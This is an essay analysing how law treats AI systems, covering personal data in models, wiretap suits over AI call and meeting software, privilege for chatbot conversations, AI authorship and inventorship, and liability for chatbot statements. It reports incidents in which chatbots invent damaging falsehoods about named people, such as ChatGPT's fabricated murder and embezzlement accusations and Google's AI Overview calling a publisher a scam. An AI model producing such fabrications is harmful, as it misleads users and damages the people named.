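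In *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (2024), who enforces the GDPR in that German city-state, rejected the comparison with a database and concluded that a language model stores no personal data. A typical program splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the commissioner argued that the model holds only numbers relating such tokens to one another. In some contexts, for example, "Mü" precedes "ller" more often than it precedes "he", as in *Mühe*, the German word for effort. To the commissioner, this is a pattern in the German language, not information about a woman named Mia Müller.

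The commissioner then turned to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each can point to a particular person or to something that person owns. The commissioner thought that neither the fragment "ller" nor the numbers that connect the fragments point to anyone. On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but they have no rights over the model itself. Other companies would also be allowed to use a model even if its developer broke privacy law in training it.

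The argument about tokens would apply equally to a text file, which stores "Mia Müller has lied" as codes for letters. None of those codes points to her, but the file plainly contains personal data. The question is whether the codes or parameters together yield information about her, as the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B yield *Harry Potter*. The commissioner adds, correctly, that nobody can fully reconstruct a training dataset from a model, but Mia Müller has reason to worry if people can reconstruct just the sentence about her.

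The commissioner's reply to the evidence from extraction is stronger. Researchers have made models reproduce training data about people, but a match may be a coincidence, and checking it requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. One team spent only about $200 on queries, but the commissioner points out that they also needed expertise, time and nine terabytes of text for comparison. This argument is serious for an obscure person whose details appear once in a dataset, but much less convincing for a politician whose birthday anyone can get by asking the model.

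In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on when AI models count as anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. They must consider how likely it is that someone could get personal data about people in the training dataset out of the model, whether through an attack or an ordinary question. According to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an explanation from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company must show with evidence that this likelihood is "insignificant".

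The Hamburg commissioner considered the form in which a model keeps information, an approach that lets a company rely on how language models work in general. The EDPB considered what people can get out of a model, so a company needs test results for its own model, because two models can differ greatly in how much they have memorised. Neither regulator asked whether a model remembers as a person does. The EDPB's test seems better suited to a privacy law, because someone whose address appears in a chatbot's answer suffers the same harm however the model stored it.

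Other authorities have taken similar positions. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when announcing a public consultation that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was dismayed by the Hamburg paper and found it "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models store no private data. Her bill, which became law in 2024, also uses a functional test, providing that personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it.

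### False memories

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, concern false claims that a model could not have remembered, because the things they described never happened. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had offered to block answers but said it could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of a man who, ChatGPT had falsely said, was convicted of murdering two of his children. The story also included true details, such as his home town.

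The EDPB's test fits these complaints badly because the murder was presumably not in the training data, so no one could extract it. But a false statement about a named man is still personal data when it appears on a user's screen, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Even the Hamburg commissioner's discussion paper concludes that a person who types her name into a chatbot and gets false information about herself can ask the organisation running the chatbot to correct the output. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT had also warned in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax, that "technical impossibility" does not excuse a failure to comply.

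Whether the model itself holds personal data matters more to the remedy. After OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, the chatbot stopped producing the false story about the Norwegian man, but noyb argued that the story might still be in the model. If the Hamburg commissioner is right, correcting the answers is enough. If the EDPB's approach leads a regulator to find personal data in the model, the man might also demand a change to its parameters. The Hamburg commissioner thought that any such specific change would risk the model's overall functionality.

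### A tape recorder or a friend on the line

American lawsuits about AI and privacy have mostly concerned listening. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) forbids secret listening on phone calls and other private communications. Section 631 applies to anyone who, without the consent of all parties, "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn" the contents of a message in transit. A party to a conversation does not legally count as an eavesdropper on it, so when a customer phones a business that uses AI software, the software's supplier wants the judge to treat the supplier as part of the business.

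California judges draw on two older cases about people to decide whether software eavesdrops. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to someone else. He had not violated section 631, because the other speaker knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this was eavesdropping, because the husband had lost control over who heard his words first-hand. The court added that such an "unannounced second auditor" could be "a person or mechanical device", so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that software listens as a person does.

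In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), users of the diet company Noom's website sued over software from a vendor, FullStory, that let Noom replay visitors' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Judge Laurel Beeler compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. She held that FullStory was an extension of Noom because nobody had alleged that FullStory used the recordings for itself.

Judge Charles Breyer disagreed with this approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023), a similar case about an insurance website and a vendor called ActiveProspect. He asked whether the vendor was capable of using its records for other purposes, even if it had never done so. A company that keeps a recording on its servers might pass it on for its own reasons, which a tape recorder cannot do.

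Breyer gave two reasons. Section 631 has a separate clause that penalises the use of intercepted information, which would be redundant if violating the listening clause also required using what was heard. The court in *Ribas* also had not asked what the friend meant to do with the information. These are good reasons, but Breyer did not need them to decide the case, because he dismissed it for being filed too late. Other trial judges have since adopted his view.

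The two tests give different answers only when a vendor could use the data but does not:

| What the vendor does with a call | Extension test (*Graham*) | Capability test (*Javier*) |
|---|---|---|
| keeps it for the business and cannot use it otherwise | part of the business | part of the business |
| keeps it for the business but could use it for itself | part of the business | third party |
| uses it to improve its own products | third party | third party |

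In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to Verizon, Hulu and other companies sued Google over its Cloud Contact Center AI, which those companies used for customer service. According to Law360's page on *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, the callers accused Google of eavesdropping with a "human-like" product. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 with permission to amend it. Her order (*Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) concerned a single caller to Verizon. Google argued that it only supplied a software tool, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. On 10 February 2025 Lin let the amended claim proceed. She adopted the capability test, under which it didn't matter how human the product sounded. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims*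 (2025) described the test as an expansive reading of the statute.

### The pizza order

Six months later, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test to software that answers the phone. Eliza Taylor had called a Domino's in California. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and took her order, name, address and credit card details. She alleged that nobody told her the voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose software took orders for more than a thousand restaurants.

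ConverseNow called itself an extension of Domino's. But it advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and Judge Illston relied on such statements in refusing to dismiss the case. AI companies in copyright cases defend their copying by saying that their models learn, but here the claim that the software learned from callers counted against ConverseNow, because it suggested that the company was using the calls for its own benefit.

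ConverseNow also argued that it could not have intercepted the call because it was answering the call itself. Illston replied that customers call Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. Her reply is consistent with what callers expect, but the comparison with the friend in *Ribas* is strained, because that friend overheard two other people and Taylor was apparently talking only to the software. If Domino's had hired a human answering service, the person taking the order would have been the other party to the call. The comparison fits better when ConverseNow's human agents listen in, as they sometimes do to help with complicated orders and to help the software handle similar ones.

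A restaurant customer may have little to gain from suing alone, but CIPA allows $5,000 per violation. If 100,000 calls violated it, damages could reach $500 million. The vendor could therefore owe far more than its software contract is worth if a court treats its product as a listener rather than a tool.

### Otter.ai and the uninvited listener

Otter.ai sells a program that joins online meetings, records them and writes a transcript. The plaintiff in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the first of the lawsuits behind *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, had no Otter account, but another participant's program recorded him. The plaintiffs say Otter uses such conversations to train its models without everyone's consent. Otter says it only provides a service to the host.

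The plaintiffs have also argued that Otter's tool is a distinct legal person acting as a third party, according to *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026). This is an unusually literal comparison to a person, and the plaintiffs don't need it, because a company like Otter can eavesdrop on a meeting through a program that isn't a legal person.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretap claims against Otter to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she relied on the allegation that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes. Such use would make Otter a third party under either test, so there is little need to choose between them.

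Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that Otter had acted as an eavesdropper. Lee was only deciding a motion to dismiss.

Lee let claims under federal wiretap law and an Illinois biometric data law go ahead, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, with permission to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Claims for invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, as O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. Plaintiffs who merely called their conversations "sensitive" had not given enough detail.

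Federal law is usually more lenient toward AI notetakers because it requires only one participant's consent. But that consent is no defense if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or tort. O'Connell writes that Lee found it plausible that this exception applied in the case against Otter. The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola* relies on it too. Granola's program captures audio directly from the user's computer, so other participants see no extra name in the meeting, and the complaint says Granola advertises this as an advantage. Bleicher and Landis (2026) observe in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that whether the vendor visibly takes part in the meeting may not be the key question.

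A human notetaker would probably also use discretion about what to send to whom. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in an online meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, the program Fireflies.ai kept transcribing her colleagues' conversation and then sent her the transcript. In it, someone hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026, Clifford Chance reports.

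### When the evidence comes in

Most of these plaintiffs have so far had to allege only that software could misuse a conversation, but they will eventually have to show more than that. In April 2025, Breyer (2025) granted summary judgment to the defendants in *Torres v Prudential Financial Inc*. The case also concerned software from ActiveProspect, the vendor he had refused to treat as a mere tape recorder in *Javier*. He found no evidence that ActiveProspect had read visitors' communications, or tried to, while they were in transit.

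That distinction between recording and reading may help vendors that only store data. It helps a company much less if its AI transcribes and analyses a call as people speak, because software that does more with speech is less like a tape recorder. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case in which a judge thought that undisclosed software that spots phrases, analyses the conversation and detects the speaker's mood could amount to eavesdropping.

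Courts still reach different results. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over an AI telephone service that transcribed calls to dental clinics, but the plaintiff had sued only under federal law. In mid-2026 a judge in California granted summary judgment to Papa John's and a call-centre contractor. That decision might narrow wiretap suits, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026).

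Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and an AI system's capability may also be too little to meet that requirement. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. The judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because it alleged that Gemini could read sensitive messages but did not identify any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed. Bleicher and Landis report that the users have since amended the complaint. The plaintiff in a newer suit, over a SoundHound program that answered calls to a Chipotle restaurant, filed in a California state court, where the injury requirement can be less strict.

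Plaintiffs have also begun to bring wiretap claims over ChatGPT and Grok. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, thinks the *Otter* ruling offers clues to how judges will treat these claims. A chatbot seems harder to compare to an uninvited listener when someone types a message to it herself, because she knows it will receive her words, though she may not expect its maker to keep them.

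### Telling a lawyer, a stranger or a notebook

People tell chatbots about their legal troubles, and their opponents in court want to read the conversations. Two rules of American law might keep those conversations private. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, so that clients can speak frankly. A client usually loses the privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, so that one side cannot exploit the other's preparation. Sharing that material normally forfeits the protection only if the recipient is the opponent or is likely to pass it on to the opponent.

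If a chatbot is like a lawyer, attorney-client privilege might apply to what a user tells it. If it is like a stranger, the privilege does not apply, but work-product protection still may. If it is like a notebook, the user has not disclosed anything to anyone. In February 2026, two federal judges reached different results on these questions.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had produced with Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot on his own initiative to work out possible defences, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Federal agents found copies when they searched his home.

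On privilege, he reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that no lawyer had told Heppner to consult it. He also thought Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations for training and to disclose them to others, including the authorities. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers.

The absence of a lawyer is a better reason to deny privilege than the privacy policy. Email providers may also hand messages over to the authorities, but a client does not normally lose the privilege by emailing her lawyer. Still, Rakoff's point about the privacy policy resembles the test in the wiretap cases, where a company can count as an eavesdropper if it is free to use a conversation for its own purposes. The same freedom can make the company an outsider when its customer claims that the conversation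 was confidential.

Rakoff also refused work-product protection, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the Eastern District of Michigan granted that protection to a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The company wanted records of how she had used ChatGPT and similar programs in the case. Patti denied the request, reasoning that she had not forfeited the protection by using ChatGPT, because such programs are tools, not people.

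This result did not depend on the comparison with a tool. Even if typing something into ChatGPT is like telling an OpenAI employee, OpenAI was not Warner's opponent and was unlikely to pass her notes to the company she was suing. The comparison also leaves out that ChatGPT, unlike a notebook, sends what the user writes to another company's servers. That difference would matter more to a claim of attorney-client privilege, which can be lost if an outsider learns what was said.

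The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Warner was doing the work a lawyer would otherwise have done for her, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly protects documents a party prepares for litigation, as well as those a lawyer prepares. The decisions may still conflict over a civil litigant who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot without being asked to. Patti's reasoning would probably protect that litigant's notes, but Rakoff's probably would not.

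A lawyer's involvement can also help protect exchanges with an AI model. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have functioned like a trained professional assisting a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege can cover a client's communications with such a professional. In 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín treated prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT as work product. She did so because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case, and she did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was more like an assistant or a notebook.

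## Creating: can a model be an author, an inventor or an employee?

Warner kept her ChatGPT records private partly because a judge thought such programs were tools, not people. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has spent years asking courts to treat a machine as the person a legal rule refers to. He built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which made a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On the copyright application, he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture in 2019 because no human had created it.

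Thaler's lawyers argued that his AI system should count as the author, so that a copyright would exist, and that the copyright belonged to Thaler. They accepted that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot own anything.

### The machine as author

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" but does not define "author". In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, argued that the Act already accepts authors that are not human, since companies have been authors for over a century. He added that a company registering a work does not have to tell the Copyright Office about any person who contributed to it.

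The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, looked at the assumptions about authors in the rest of the Act. The first two columns below follow her opinion, and the third adds the companies Thaler relied on.

| What the Act provides | A machine | A company |
|---|---|---|
| The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists | cannot own property | can own property |
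| Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | has no life in this sense | has none either |
| A widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit certain rights | has no family | has none either |
| The owner must sign a transfer | cannot sign | signs through its officers |
| Protection of unpublished works ignores the author's nationality or domicile | has neither | has a legal home |
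| Joint authors intend to merge their contributions | intends nothing, according to Millett | acts on its staff's intentions |

Millett also noted that wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that authors use.

Thaler's best reply was to the rows on lifespan and family, because a company has neither and can still be an author in law. The court answered that the Act says an employer is "considered" the author of what an employee creates as part of the job. It read that word as passing on to the employer the rights in a work that a human being made first. On this reading, a film studio can be an author because people made the film.

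Millett conceded that no single provision sets a requirement for authorship. Authors may be childless, and in the nineteenth century copyright protected books by married women, who could not legally own the copyrights. The second example fits awkwardly with her earlier statement that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author, though the women wrote under older statutes. Her argument is stronger when she reads the provisions together, and history supports it, because the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act.

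Thaler's comparison failed because the statute, as Millett read it, covers only human authors, however much a machine's work resembles theirs. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the Creativity Machine was creative. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* criticizes Thaler's opponents for assuming that machines can only "slavishly emulate their programmers". That assumption is doubtful for modern systems, but a judge could reject it and still read the statute as Millett did. Her court also imagined machines that respond to financial incentives, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left them to Congress.

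### The machine as employee

Thaler's second argument was that the machine had made the picture as an employee does, so he should count as the author. It failed three times, for three different reasons:

- The Copyright Office's Review Board said that Thaler and the machine had no contract.
- The trial judge said that the picture had never had a copyright, so there was nothing for an employer to acquire.
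- The appeals court said that a work made for hire must still be a work of authorship, which requires a human creator.

The trial judge's reason shows the flaw in the comparison most clearly. The rule on works made for hire decides who gets a copyright when both the maker of a work and the person who paid for it might claim one, but it cannot create a copyright where none exists.

Another argument in Abbott's petition has the same problem. It relied on accession, the old property rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. That rule determines who owns the calf once it exists, but not whether the law should recognise a new kind of property.

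Thaler also argued that he himself was the author, because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. In the trial court, he had said that he gave the machine instructions. But he later told lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal commentary website, that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. If that is true, his claim to authorship would have been weak even if he had raised it with the Copyright Office.

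The appeals court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not change the rule by ordinary legislation. The court also did not decide how much of a work a person must contribute when using AI. Wolters Kluwer's paper *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since the person who used the AI can be named as the author. That seems too optimistic, because the Copyright Office has also rejected applications from people who named themselves.

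On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had recommended that it decline, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse it, and federal judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

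### The machine as inventor

Thaler had already lost a similar argument in patent law. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that this word ordinarily means a human being. Another provision requires an inventor to swear that he or she believes "himself or herself" to be the original inventor. The patent case was easier than the copyright one because the copyright statute doesn't define an author.

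The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, holding that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler argued that he was entitled to the patents anyway because he owned DABUS, but the court held that owning a machine does not give someone the right to patent what it devises. The judges also remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, but he maintained that DABUS had made the inventions.

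### Users who call the model a tool

Others have claimed authorship in the way the British judges suggested. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and used hundreds or thousands of prompts to make its pictures with the image generator Midjourney. Kashtanova's side told the Copyright Office that Midjourney was merely "an assistive tool". In February 2023 the Office replied, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that Midjourney "generates images in an unpredictable way" and that Kashtanova had not controlled it the way a person controls a tool. The Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual pictures.

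When Thaler said that his machine worked on its own, the government answered that machines are tools. The government took the opposite position when Kashtanova said that Midjourney was a tool, answering that Midjourney had produced the pictures largely on its own.

The Office can hold both positions because "tool" has two meanings here. In Thaler's case it meant a thing that cannot hold an author's rights, and in Kashtanova's a thing whose user decides what the result looks like. When a machine is a tool only in the first sense, the picture has no author and anyone may copy it.

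### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is now challenging the Office's position in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. He entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, which produced four images each time. He chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. He applied for registration without mentioning AI, but the Office knew from press coverage that he had used it.

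The Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes to the picture if he gave up any claim to the part that Midjourney generated. He declined, and sued when the Office refused to register the whole picture. In August 2025 he told the judge that using Midjourney was like using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

The comparison with a camera goes back to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which a company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court found that Sarony was the author because he had decided beforehand what the picture would look like, posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light.

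The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen did nothing comparable. It likens him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and accepts one of several attempts. The painter is the author of the picture, no matter how many attempts the collector rejected.

As evidence, the Office shows what Midjourney made from other people's prompts. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got four bunnies. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and one "looks distinctly unhappy". The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers of different shapes and shades of green. Midjourney's instructions warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

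Allen replies that luck has never ruled out copyright. A photographer who happens to be in the right place can own the picture. In 1951 the Second Circuit suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the result as his own. The Copyright Office answers that the engraver would be adopting his own slip, whereas Allen wants to adopt something that Midjourney made. It also says that randomness alone does not prevent registration, but it treats the variety of images from a single prompt as evidence that the prompt did not determine their appearance.

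This argument is better than one from unpredictability alone, which would also threaten wildlife photographers' claims to authorship. It makes the dispute about how much of the picture Allen decided. His 624 prompts produced at least 2,496 images. Picking one of that many takes about eleven yes-or-no choices, too few to settle where the figures stand, what they wear and how the light falls.

Allen may have specified much more in his prompts, but he has refused to disclose them, saying that it would be like explaining a magic trick. He told the Office that they covered such things as subject, tone, colours, composition and style. Without the prompts, a judge cannot tell whether "composition" meant the position of every figure or just a wide view of a stage. The secrecy probably hurts his case, since he is the one claiming that the details were his.

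The comparison with a commissioned painter has its own weakness. A collector can buy the copyright from the painter, but Allen has no one to buy it from. The Office treats Midjourney as enough like a painter to displace him as author, but Midjourney cannot legally be an author itself. This result is consistent with the Office's test, though it may seem unfair to Allen. The test is whether the person claiming the copyright produced the expression, whether or not anyone else can claim it. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court refused copyright in a wildflower garden because its form came from nature, which is not an author either.

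Both sides have asked for summary judgment. Law360 lists the Office's January 2026 filing as the latest development, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. A win for the Office would not settle the question for newer image generators, because its brief says the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image in plain English. A user who tells such a model to make one dress red and move a lamp to the left has decided those details, provided the model changes nothing else.

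### Beijing and Germany

The Beijing Internet Court accepted the comparison of an AI model to a tool in 2023. A man had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had published it without permission. The court found that the man was the author because he had chosen the prompts and settings and made successive adjustments. It reasoned that "in essence, it is still humans that use tools to create", as Wolters Kluwer quotes it.

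In the first German decision on the question, a judge refused copyright in three AI-generated logos. According to Wolters Kluwer, the judge said that for the logos to be protected, the AI system would, "figuratively speaking", have to be more like an aid than something autonomous. The judge compared prompting to manual craftsmanship, which does not in itself express the maker's personality.

Neither court thought that the machine could be the author, but they disagreed about whether writing and revising prompts counts as making creative choices. Calling the model a tool does not answer that, because tools differ in how much of the work they leave to the user. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that a generator is unlike a brush or a word processor because it completes the work from its own statistical inferences. This is convincing for a short prompt,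 but less so for a picture that someone has corrected piece by piece.

A legislature can avoid the comparison. Elmahjub explains that under a British statute of 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Under such a rule, a user might hold the copyright without showing that the machine worked like a camera.

### Authorship and responsibility

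A ruling that a machine cannot be an author does not determine who must pay if its output harms someone. Millett's points about heirs, signatures and lifespans concern who can hold a copyright and pass it on, so they would not help a judge decide a claim for damages. If Midjourney had given Allen a close copy of another artist's painting, that artist could still sue even though the copy had no author. The judge would then have to decide whether Allen, Midjourney's maker or both were responsible for it.

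Thaler's employee argument also leaves open whether a machine can be an employee for other legal purposes, and none of the three decisions depended on that question. Abbott, his lawyer, asked for that status "solely for purposes of" the rule on works made for hire. The limit suited Thaler, because employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Whether that rule extends to AI agents is a separate question.

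Claiming authorship can also be risky. Someone who tells a court that he determined every detail of a picture will find it hard to blame the software if the picture defames a neighbour. But losing the authorship claim would not excuse him, because he still chose to publish the picture, even if Midjourney's software determined the face and the lighting.

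## Speaking and knowing: whose statement is it, and whose state of mind counts?

When a chatbot invents an accusation, the user who asked the question is usually the first person to read it, whereas someone who publishes a defamatory picture has at least seen it. This makes it hard to apply the areas of law that deal with statements. Defamation depends on who told others something false and damaging about a person, and often on whether the speaker knew it was false. Negligent misrepresentation depends on whether someone who gave wrong information took reasonable care. In a contract dispute, a judge may have to decide whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake.

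A human speaker chooses the words and either knows or doesn't know that they are false. With a chatbot, a program generates the words, and the people who might know they are false work for a company and have never seen them. Comparing a chatbot to a person can help either side. A plaintiff can liken it to an employee, which would make the company answerable for what the chatbot tells customers, while the company can liken it to an independent person and argue that someone else was speaking.

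### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the regular fare and the bereavement fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

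The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

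The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the airline did not use those words. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped Air Canada, because the airline would normally have been liable if someone in its call centre had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. It needed the chatbot to be like a stranger with no connection to the airline, which is hard to believe of a program on its own website.

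The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* reports that the tribunal thought visitors should not have to check one part of a website against another, and that it awarded Moffatt $812.02 in total. But the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that apparently nobody had offered evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had programmed it. The tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer, which comes close to making the airline liable for any mistake. The decision does not bind any court, and a judge in a larger case would probably want more evidence.

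### Google's own words

On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave much fuller reasons for attributing an AI system's statement to the company that runs it. When someone typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, then began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscription traps and repeatedly changing its name to avoid detection. The AI system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

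Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages generally has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that the overview was based on such pages and that users could check the links. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in new words, under its own headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They added that only Google could influence the algorithms.

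They also pointed out that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages over an accusation none of them had made. If Google was not responsible either, the publisher might have no remedy. This is probably their best argument, and it does not depend on whether the program resembles a human author.

The judges did not think the links excused Google. German courts already hold publishers liable for self-contained headlines, even though a reader could read more inside the newspaper. The judges added that if everyone knew they had to check each overview against its sources, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

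The judges did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew, because a German claimant can get an injunction without proving fault. When Google relied on freedom of opinion, they gave that interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and was not anyone's conviction. They could still treat the statement as Google's, since a company can control how a statement comes about without believing it. Whether American law protects chatbot output as speech is a separate question.

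Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026) considers the error ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal.

### The complaint that ChatGPT could not open

In American defamation law, a private person who shows that a company made a false statement must normally also prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which does not require ill will, only that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

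In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge applied both standards to ChatGPT. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how the false statement arose. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the complaint, it produced a message that it could not open links. When he tried again, it generated a summary that wrongly described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

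Walters sued OpenAI. In a motion to dismiss, the company said Riehl had "misused the software tool intentionally", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. The motion failed, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each of which was sufficient by itself, as Tedone (2026) stresses in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

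Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit was also more recent than the information available to the version he was using.

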